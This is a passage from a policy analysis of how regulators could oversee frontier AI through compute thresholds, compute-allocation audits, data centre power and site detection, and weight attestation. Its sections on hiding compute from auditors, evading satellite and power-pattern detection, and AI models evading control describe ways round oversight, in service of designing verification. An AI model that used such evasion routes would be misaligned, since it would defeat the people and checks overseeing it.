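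Nesov once estimated that Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 operations to train its Opus 4 models, but now thinks several of them were below 10^26, the threshold for counting as a frontier developer. Kaplan writes that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. A single model above the threshold would make Anthropic a frontier developer, and Nesov thinks its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, probably crossed it. But if a careful outsider can be wrong by a factor of three, a regulator can't rely on public estimates to decide whether a company has crossed the threshold.

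### Falling compute requirements

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a given ability takes 10^26 operations today, then t years later it takes

10^26 / 6^t,

which falls to 10^25 when 6^t = 10, or after about 15 months. At a slower rate of threefold a year, it would take about 25 months. The table converts the sixfold rate into H100s, again at 35 per cent utilisation for 90 days.

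| Years from now | Operations for the same ability | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 37,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6,100 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 170 |

The last row shows a serious problem for any rule based on chips or compute, because a cluster of 170 chips would fit in an ordinary server room. The table somewhat overstates the problem, since it assumes that everyone can use the best methods as soon as they exist. Companies keep many of their methods secret, and smaller developers need time to reproduce them.

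Smaller developers also have strong reasons to catch up on efficiency. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute last year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so the smaller companies have to get more out of each chip. Distillation makes this easier, because a developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers without repeating the research behind the stronger model.

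A limit on compute wouldn't necessarily stop training methods from improving. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute needed to develop each one. Among the innovations that needed substantial resources, the compute required doubled each year. Barnett still concluded that compute caps alone would be unlikely to slow this progress much, which makes sense if many useful ideas take little compute to test.

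backslashN sees this as very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. One proposal, called Plan A, would make advances in training methods public on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If the necessary cluster is small, publishing the methods helps people whom nobody is watching. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and this year's new methods are three times as efficient, a model of that level would still take 10^26. Those inputs are guesses, but the reply is right that a lower compute requirement matters only once it brings a dangerous ability within reach of someone unmonitored. At sixfold a year, it would take only another 15 months to bring Nesov's figure down to 10^25.

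### More models above the line

Algorithms are improving, and chips are also getting cheaper and more numerous, so more developers can afford a training run of any fixed size. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A regulator could examine a dozen models a year in detail but would struggle with a hundred.

Because of these two trends, a legislature would have to lower a threshold to keep catching the same dangerous abilities as training becomes more efficient, but raise it to keep the number of covered models manageable. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast was that it would cover only 14 to 16 models a year. A moving threshold suits dangers that appear first in the newest models,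 such as unfamiliar ways of evading control. It is poorly suited to biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make one doesn't become safer when a bigger model comes out.

A California bill introduced on 7 December, Assembly Bill 1, would strengthen SB 53 and lower its threshold to 10^25, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that this threshold would cover start-ups.

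Sacks is probably right about that. At 35 per cent utilisation, 10^25 operations take about eight million H100-hours, which cost $16 million at an illustrative rent of $2 an hour. Many start-ups have raised more. Whether this is a problem depends on what the law requires of them. A start-up could easily tell the state that it had done the run, but it might not survive having to house a team of outside inspectors. Mowshowitz, who supports AB 1, says its meaningful restrictions fall only on the frontier labs. SB 53 already uses a revenue test to separate frontier labs from start-ups.

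In 2024, Heim and Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter. They argued that regulators should look more closely at a model that crosses the threshold, and that what they find should determine what the developer has to do. Epoch AI also suggests using compute to select models for scrutiny rather than to predict their abilities. Flagging a harmless model by mistake does little harm if the only consequence is a form and some tests.

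A compute threshold can still miss a dangerous model, and it will miss more each year it goes unchanged. California's yearly review of its definitions, which starts in January, would be frequent enough if its recommendations became law quickly. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls sixfold a year, each year's delay lets through models as capable as those that needed six times as much compute a year earlier.

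### How companies divide their compute

A limit on the final training run does not cover the experiments that came before it, which is a large omission if better methods are the main source of progress. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Several recent proposals therefore cover all of a company's chip use, including the shares that go to research on stronger models, to safety and to customers.

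Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking compute allocation, how much AI research is done by AI itself, and how well people oversee AI agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, and research driven by AI took about 12 per cent.

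Both figures are shares of Anthropic's research compute, not its total compute. If research used 60 per cent of the total, safety would have used 3.6 per cent. The figures could also overlap, since an AI agent can work on safety. They cover only one week, and a company that had just started a big training run would report a very different split from one that had just finished.

California's Senate Bill 27 (SB 27), the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would require large developers to report each month how they divide their compute between risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill, and Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* adds that independent evaluators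 would verify the reports.

The California bill would go beyond reporting by capping the share of compute that companies spend on recursive self-improvement and making them wait before using a new model internally to train others, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. The office could also require companies to spend a minimum share of compute on risk mitigation, though Data Governance Signal says it would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them. The legislature has not yet considered the bill.

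Focal News describes the cap as a limit on self-improvement, while Mowshowitz describes it as a limit on all AI research and development. A cap on self-improvement needs the definition that Lorica found missing from earlier proposals. A cap on all AI research is easier to apply but restricts work that humans direct. Mowshowitz reports that roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, thinks well of AB 1 but worries about SB 27's use of fractional compute caps.

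A company can get around a cap on the share of its compute used for research by increasing its total compute. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, uses 60,000 for research, and faces a cap of 50 per cent. It can cut research to 50,000 chips, or it can rent 20,000 more chips, use them for customers, perhaps by offering a free service, and continue its research unchanged. A cap on the share also allows a large company to do far more research than a small one. If a developer's total compute tripled in a year, its research compute could triple too without breaching the cap.

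It also matters whether compute for safety comes from serving customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that can take chips for safety from either. In a scenario where going at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, taking chips from customers and doing the safety work early cut the chance to 51 per cent. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research came within a percentage point of that. This suggests that a minimum share of compute for safety could matter as much as a cap on capability research. However, the numbers depend on assumptions about how much safety research helps, and nobody has good evidence on that.

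### Who could check the split

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company might produce these reports. The company would log every job with its chip-hours, its owner, and the model or data involved. It would convert chip-hours on different chips into a common unit, then use both AI systems and people to label each job as capabilities work or not. A third-party auditor would verify the result, and the company would publish it, perhaps every two weeks.

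Dividing compute by purpose takes many judgements, as Dean and Larsen's made-up example shows. Capabilities research accounts for 64 per cent of the compute, serving customers 19 per cent, idle chips 7 per cent, systems that watch for misuse 4 per cent, and other research 4 per cent. The last 2 per cent goes to serving customers whose conversations the company then trains on, so it both provides a service and produces training data. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. A company that counted work that improves both as safety work would report a larger safety share from the same logs.

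An AI company could move chip-hours between categories by choosing how to label a project, much as a multinational moves profit between subsidiaries by choosing what they pay to use its brand name. An auditor would have no outside record of the project's purpose to check the label against.

Dean and Larsen suggest that the company publish descriptions of a random sample of, say, 30 projects it labelled as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a fraction q of that compute has the wrong label, the chance that at least one mislabelled project appears in the sample is

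1 − (1 − q)^30.

The chance that the sample includes mislabelled compute is 96 per cent if a tenth of the compute has the wrong label and 45 per cent if a fiftieth has. These are good odds for such a small sample, and a new sample every two weeks would improve them. But the check works only if the auditor chooses the sample and someone can recognise a misleading description. Staff who worked on a project could do that more easily than an outsider, so protection for whistleblowers would help.

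Some compute may never enter the logs. Dean and Larsen worry particularly about companies using outside compute, for instance by paying a contractor to run experiments on the contractor's chips. Customers can also ask the developer not to keep their conversations, so an auditor can't read them. An affiliate could pose as a customer and use that privacy to generate training data.

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown. With extra measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat, which would be low by the standards of business income tax. But if the error is a share of total compute, a company with 500,000 H100s could hide the work of 30,000, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 110 days at 35 per cent utilisation. The method could therefore verify that a company had halved its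 research, but it couldn't rule out a hidden frontier model.

Someone also has to appoint and pay the auditors. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessors. An evaluator the company invited may hesitate to accuse it. SB 27 would make independent checks compulsory, but Becker says the cost is still being worked out. Enforcement also depends on penalties. Dean and Larsen would start by putting the reports in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, then move them to financial disclosures or another channel with real liability.

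Outsiders can already partly estimate how AI companies use computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the amounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI each use for research and for running models, including what they rent. Cloud companies' records could make these totals much more certain. Neither the estimates nor the records can separate safety research from other research.

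### The grades for compute

| Quantity | Independent record | Few reporters | Common unit | Hard to hide or move | Hard to do without | Link to purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's total compute | Fair: chip sales and cloud bills | Strong: a few large developers | Fair: chips need converting | Fair: contractors and foreign sites | Fair: better methods | Weak: includes ordinary customer use |
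| Training compute of one model | Weak: the developer's logs | Strong at 10^26, fair at 10^25 | Fair: precision and disputed items | Weak: one run can look like several jobs | Weak: perhaps sixfold savings a year | Fair, and falling |
| Shares for research, safety and customers | Weak: the company labels the work | Strong: five developers under SB 27 | Weak: no agreed line between categories | Weak: new labels or outside compute | Fair: cheaper experiments | Fair: tracks speed and effort, not one model's danger |

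The independent record of training compute gets a weak grade only for companies with enough chips to have crossed the threshold. For all others, the chip count puts a ceiling on training compute that is nearly as good as an employer's wage report, and a regulator could use it to excuse thousands of small companies from reporting. The ceiling would excuse fewer companies if the threshold were lower, because a company running its chips at full speed for 90 days needs about 12,900 H100s to reach 10^26 operations but only about 1,290 to reach 10^25.

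## Electricity and data centre sites

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre needs equipment to bring in a lot of power and remove a lot of heat. At large sites, much of this equipment stands outdoors, where anyone can photograph it. An inspector with no access to a company's logs can use it to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and from that roughly how many chips they hold.

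A data centre's power capacity is the most power it can draw at any moment, while its energy use is the total electricity it draws over a period, such as a year. Its IT power is the part of the capacity that goes to computers, and the rest goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI puts the combined capacity of 96 AI data centres at 19.6 gigawatts, of which 15.1 gigawatts is IT power. Such sites typically draw an average of 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

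A site's IT power includes the rest of the servers and the network as well as the AI chips. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. By default, Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies a chip's power by 1.74 to account for the other IT equipment, then by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other overheads. An H100 therefore adds about 1.2 kilowatts to a site's IT power and, with the higher overhead, about 1.7 kilowatts to its total power. At that overhead, a law that capped sites at 10 megawatts would allow about 14,000 H100s if the cap covered only chip power, but about 5,900 if it covered total power.

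### Why an energy limit drifts

Newer chips do more computing for each unit of electricity. In Epoch AI's catalogue, the largest site by IT power is Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, which has 1,037 MW and computing capacity equal to 818,000 H100 chips. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has less power, 946 MW, but about a third more computing capacity.

The computing a site gets from each megawatt can also change over time. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska had computing equal to 199,000 H100s on 237 MW in September 2026, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. That is a rise from about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt to about 2,290, or a factor of roughly 1.65 a year. One site with a mixture of old and new chips is a rough guide to the industry, but computing per megawatt is clearly rising.

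If training methods also improve sixfold a year, the electricity needed to reach a given ability falls about tenfold each year (1.65 × 6). To keep blocking that ability, a legislature would have to cut its energy cap by 90 per cent annually. The cap would soon restrict ordinary computing unrelated to frontier AI.

### What gives a large site away

According to Epoch AI, three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite images. Cooling units with fans surround the building or cover its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows beside it. A substation connects it to the grid, and even sites that start with their own power plant almost always connect eventually.

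Analysts can estimate a data centre's power use from its cooling equipment. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, Epoch AI's model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Most estimates are less accurate, and Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. The model once gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for the building, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

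American developers normally need an air quality permit for diesel generators and gas turbines, because these pollute the air. The permits help because the applications may list the number of generators, the planned buildings and the owner. But plans change after companies file them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images with public statements about a site in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. It found that construction timelines, permits and company announcements did not always match what was on the ground.

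Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Analysts who rely on cooling equipment to identify sites could overlook it unless they recognised the building. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into each building.

Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its catalogue covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. The 15 per cent that Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July was a share of chips, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Much of the missing capacity may be in sites below 100 MW, which attract less news coverage.

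### How small a site can escape notice

Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW at a round one kilowatt per H100, are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. Detection becomes much harder below that size.

Cooling explains most of the drop. A 10 MW site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building is suspicious. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container, with ordinary air-conditioning units outside.

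The table adds the time each site would need to complete a training run, using the FLOP formula with 35 per cent utilisation.

| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Detection if nobody hides the site | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cooling plant | Likely | 3 days | 33 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Mostly likely | 33 days | 331 days |
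| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | Much harder | 331 days | 9 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Infeasible from images | 9 years | 90 years |

These times assume 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI believes most frontier training uses 8-bit numbers, which would halve them.

The 10 MW limit comes largely from one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that sorts satellite images into data centres and other buildings. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, at 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Four sites are too few to measure how well it finds small ones, since a classifier that finds half of them would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

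Koopmanschap and Barten say that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. As the table shows, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a 10^26 run in about a month.

How much the detection limit matters depends on the threshold in the rule. A single 1 MW site would need nine years to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations, so it poses no threat to such a rule. It would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 in 331 days, which is slow but possible for a patient developer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, would ban runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The same site could do 10^24 operations in 33 days and 10^22 in about eight hours.

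Better chips will shorten these times without making the sites easier to see. The amount of cooling equipment a site needs depends on the heat it produces, so the detection limit will stay near 10 MW even as sites of that size do more computing. At the density Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, a 1 MW site would reach 10^25 in about 145 days.

A developer could also split a training run among several sites. Ten 1 MW sites could reach 10^25 FLOP in 33 days if they lost no efficiency by working together, and each would look like an ordinary commercial building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that decentralised training weakens inspections for undeclared clusters, but that whistleblowers and chip tracking could still work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the same reason for tracking chips instead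 of relying on finding secret data centres.

### Telling training from other work

A site's size doesn't show what its owner does there. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. Miners run their machines day and night, so their electricity bills look much like an AI company's. Aluminium smelters, chip factories and paper mills also draw steady power. The proposed treaty suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has been turned into a data centre.

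More frequent power measurements can help distinguish training from serving customers. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then use less power while they exchange results, and this cycle repeats about once a second. Chips serving customers also have bursts of activity, but these are irregular because the mix of requests keeps changing.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on a site's whole power supply could detect this beat. They simulated sites where one large job, either training or serving customers, took 90 per cent of the AI power, with smaller training jobs in the background. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. This required at least two readings a second. At one reading a second, it detected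 only about a third of training runs, so an ordinary utility meter, which records a total every 15 minutes, would not work for this.

A 1 per cent false-alarm rate is too high for a regulator who checks every five minutes, because an honest site would trigger about three false alarms a day. Combining a day's readings mostly solves this problem. The best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried evaded their day-long test in only 13 per cent of runs, and it nearly doubled the computing needed to train a small model.

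The study's weakness is that it used only simulated power traces, because companies keep measurements from real sites private. The simulation of training draws on published power measurements, but the researchers built the simulation of serving customers themselves and haven't checked it against real traces. Legitimate work, such as running a model on a large batch of test questions, could also look like training. An alarm would therefore be a reason to send an inspector but wouldn't prove a breach.

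Measurements from real chips are more accurate but need closer access. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data. Training stood out mainly when the chip updated the model's weights, a step that running a finished model doesn't involve.

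Accuracy figures can hide poor results on rare categories, so Gargiulo and Kulp also reported an F1 score, which was 0.955 out of 1. This score balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each category equal weight. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) followed the same design with 300 new recordings and reported 0.933. This suggests the method is repeatable, but nobody has shown that it works across a data centre full of different chips.

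Chips also have sensors that measure their own power use. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work by Rahman and Tajdari that used these readings to identify training with 98.2 per cent accuracy on average. But the operator's software reads the sensors and could replay old readings while the chip does something else. An inspector's own probe avoids this problem, but it requires installing and guarding equipment inside someone else's building.

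Power readings are much worse at measuring how much computing took place. The energy used per operation varies with the precision of the numbers, the chip's speed and other settings that the operator controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated that, in the worst case, an energy total alone couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. With many extra checks, including repeating the declared work, the limit fell to about 6 per cent.

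### What governments collect

The United States has no comprehensive count of the electricity its data centres use. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that data centres could use 11.8 per cent of American electricity by 2030. They base this on shipments of computer equipment and assumptions about how much power each device uses. The estimate is useful for planning power stations, but a regulator couldn't use it as an independent check on chip sales, because it is itself based on equipment sales.

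The EIA is working on a direct count. In March it announced three voluntary pilot surveys, covering 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). In November it proposed an annual survey, Form EIA-872, for every data centre with at least 1 MW of IT capacity. *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports an expected 1,400 responses a year. The agency's administrator had promised a mandatory national survey, but it is unclear from the notice whether companies would have to answer.

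The EIA's survey would be a poor way to enforce an AI rule even if it were mandatory. Owners would report on themselves, and the EIA would publish only totals. The 2027 survey would ask about the previous year, so a 90-day training run might be long over before its owner reported it. The annual total would also be about the same whether a site ran at full power for three months or at a quarter of its power all year.

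The European Union set a lower threshold. Since 2024, its Energy Efficiency Directive has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT equipment to report their energy use each year. This would cover a site with only a few hundred H100s, but the owners again supply the figures.

Utilities could report their customers' electricity use to a regulator, much as employers report wages, since they already measure it for billing. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that federal regulators have approved a register to which utilities must report customers using at least 50 MW. The register covers the area of PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. Congress also passed a law on 1 December requiring the Energy Information Administration to add computing sites to Form 861, its regular survey of the power industry.

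The 50 MW threshold makes sense for protecting the grid but is high for AI safety. By the rule of thumb of one kilowatt per H100, a site just below the threshold could hold about 50,000 H100s and reach 10^26 FLOP in about 66 days. A register for AI rules would need a lower threshold, and the utility would need to know whether a customer's load came from AI chips.

A House bill would require operators of large data centres to disclose who owns each site and how much energy it uses (Edwards 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). It would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for false reports, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. The bill was introduced in late October and has not become law.

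Utility records miss electricity that a company generates for itself. TechSpot notes that xAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 across the state border in Mississippi, and Epoch AI found them in satellite images. Large turbines are easy to see and need permits, so they don't hide the site even though the utility's records are incomplete. A small generator at a 1 MW site is much easier to miss. The EIA's pilot surveys cover on-site generation, but they rely on the operators' own answers.

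Unlike a statistics agency, a grid operator can also reduce a site's power supply. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reports that large users in 13 states could face power cuts during shortages. A safety regulator can't order such cuts, and cutting off a whole data centre would also stop harmless work. Backup generators might keep the chips running until the diesel ran out.

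### How electricity does on the six tests

| Quantity | Independent record | Few reporters | Common unit | Hard to hide or move | Hard to do without | Link to purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of sites above 10 MW | Strong: images, permits and utilities | Fair: perhaps 335 to 1,325 sites worldwide | Strong, once the rule defines capacity | Fair: visible unless someone hides them | Fair: newer chips, or several small sites | Weak: includes other computing |
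| Capacity of sites below 10 MW | Fair: utility records only | Weak: many thousands of sites | Strong, with the same condition | Weak: look like ordinary buildings | Fair: newer chips | Weak |
| Energy used | Strong on the grid, weak off it | Fair: utilities | Strong: megawatt-hours | Fair: on-site generation | Weak: perhaps a tenth as much each year for the same ability | Weak: varies with chips and methods |
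| Power pattern of training | Fair: needs an inspector's meter | Fair for large sites | Weak: a probability, not an amount | Fair: disguise is costly | Fair: less regular training methods | Fair: reveals training, not its danger |

The range of 335 to 1,325 sites is a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an undercount because it leaves out many company-owned and Chinese data centres. Inspectors from many countries could manage a list of even several thousand sites. Pilz and Heim put the number of sites above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000, counting only buildings already known as data centres.

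A site's power capacity is therefore more useful for deciding where to send inspectors than for deciding what a developer may do. A 100 MW site might be used all year to answer customers' questions, and the companies that rent it often keep their contracts secret. But a developer needs about 37 MW to finish a 10^26-operation training run in 90 days at one site, and outsiders can usually find sites well below that size.

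## Model weights

A developer stores a model's weights in an ordinary computer file. The file for a model with a trillion parameters is about one terabyte if each parameter takes up one byte. Anyone with access could copy it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes, and the copy would work as well as the original. Copying costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so stolen weights, unlike stolen chips, aren't missing from where they were kept.

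A model's capability depends on the tools and thinking time it gets as well as on its weights file. The service a company sells is also distinct from the file, because the company can swap the weights behind a product without changing the product's name, or add filters that block some answers.

Engineers have become good at identifying a copy of a model's weights when someone presents it for inspection, but they have no comparable way to find a copy that someone hides. Weights still look like the natural basis for a safety rule, because they are what a thief steals, what a developer publishes and what a data centre must load to run the model. A regulator who could find every copy of a dangerous model's weights would know exactly who could use it, whereas chips and electricity show only what a company could do.

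### Proving which file it is

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Identical files always produce the same hash, and for a good hashing method nobody knows how to make two different files that share one. A developer could give a regulator the hash of a model on the day of its safety tests. An inspector could later hash the file on the company's servers and compare the two hashes, so the regulator would never need to hold the weights.

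Changing a single number in a weights file produces an unrelated hash, and developers often change their files for innocent reasons, such as fine-tuning a model or compressing its weights to make it cheaper to run. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) compress the weights inside secure hardware, which signs a record linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed copy. That record shows where the copy came from, but not that it behaves the same way. In their tests, a compressed Llama model scored 51.4 per cent on a general-knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed version, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in.

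A hash is useless if the company's server reports the right one while running a different model. Attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what it is running, is meant to prevent this. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor and publishes certificates that let anyone verify the processor's signature. As the machine starts, the processor hashes each layer of software and signs the results. An outsider can rebuild the software from its public source code and check that the hashes match.

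The software can then hash the weights it loads and include that hash in the signed statement, as *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes. The outsider learns which weights the machine is running without seeing them.

### Trials of secure hardware

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried out secure hardware with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to test a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and the participants spent most of the remaining time agreeing on what code to run.

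In the trial, both sides used stand-ins for their private assets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and the institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that these stand-ins were public, although Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes the trial as running on private data.

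Google used real secrets two years later. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside groups had tested a Gemini Flash-Lite model without seeing its weights, using prompts that Google couldn't see. Code that Google kept hidden could call only approved functions, none of which could send data out of the machine.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that these guarantees fail if the cloud provider and the processor's manufacturer collude. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. A regulator that wanted an independent record would do better to run such tests on a cloud that doesn't belong to the model's owner.

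Regulators also need to know that customers get the same model the testers saw. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the weights in the secure test match those in deployment. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype does this by attaching to each answer a signed record that identifies the weights and their audit score. But it ran on ordinary processors and cost 21.7 times as much as running the model on a graphics chip.

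Newer AI chips have greatly reduced the slowdown from confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that turning on the security features of eight Nvidia B200 chips slowed a well-configured service by about 1 to 3 per cent and training by 10 to 13 per cent. With badly configured software, the slowdown was 30 to 40 per cent. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection withstands an attack. Harack considers the technology probably good enough for commercial models, but wouldn't bet on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

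Attestation also covers only the machine that provides it, so a company could run the approved model on the servers it shows to inspectors and a different model on others. A register of chips would help, because an inspector could then ask for a signed statement from every chip the company owns.

### Rerunning a sample of requests

Rerunning works even on servers without secure hardware. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting number called a seed. If the server logs the prompt, the answer and the seed, an auditor with a trusted copy of the declared model can work out which token the model would have chosen at each point and compare it with the recorded one.

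The match is never perfect, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 98 per cent of tokens still matched when the server ran the model as claimed. It also tested whether a verifier could detect a copy of the right model with 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones, a common way to cut costs. The test scored above 0.999 after 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

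Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the auditor had to allow for several kinds of chip, the test missed the smallest changes to one model. These were small differences in how the server picked tokens, and a wholly different model would be much easier to spot.

The check takes little computing because the auditor already has the whole answer and can process all of it at once, three to five times faster than the server wrote it. Rerunning 1 per cent of requests would therefore add less than 1 per cent to the computing used.

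False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose a company secretly answers one request in a thousand with an undeclared model. A random sample of 3,000 answers has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from that model. But a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest answers would flag about 30 of them in that sample. The auditor would need to use a stricter test or pool many answers before accusing anyone.

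The auditor also has to trust the log. A company could leave out the requests it wanted to hide, and might never log its own staff's use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes all traffic on a data centre's outside connections, so that the company couldn't alter its records later. The device would not capture work that stays inside the building, including most of a training run.

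Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust logs or hardware, but they are still very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 300-token answer would take about nine days. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) discusses how specialised hardware could speed up these proofs.

These methods together are not yet enough to enforce a treaty. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that countries could not verify rules on data centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They would need to install special hardware in data centres and build a secure site that all sides had checked.

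### Copies that nobody declares

Every method so far relies on someone presenting a file, a machine or a log. The hardest cases are those in which nobody does.

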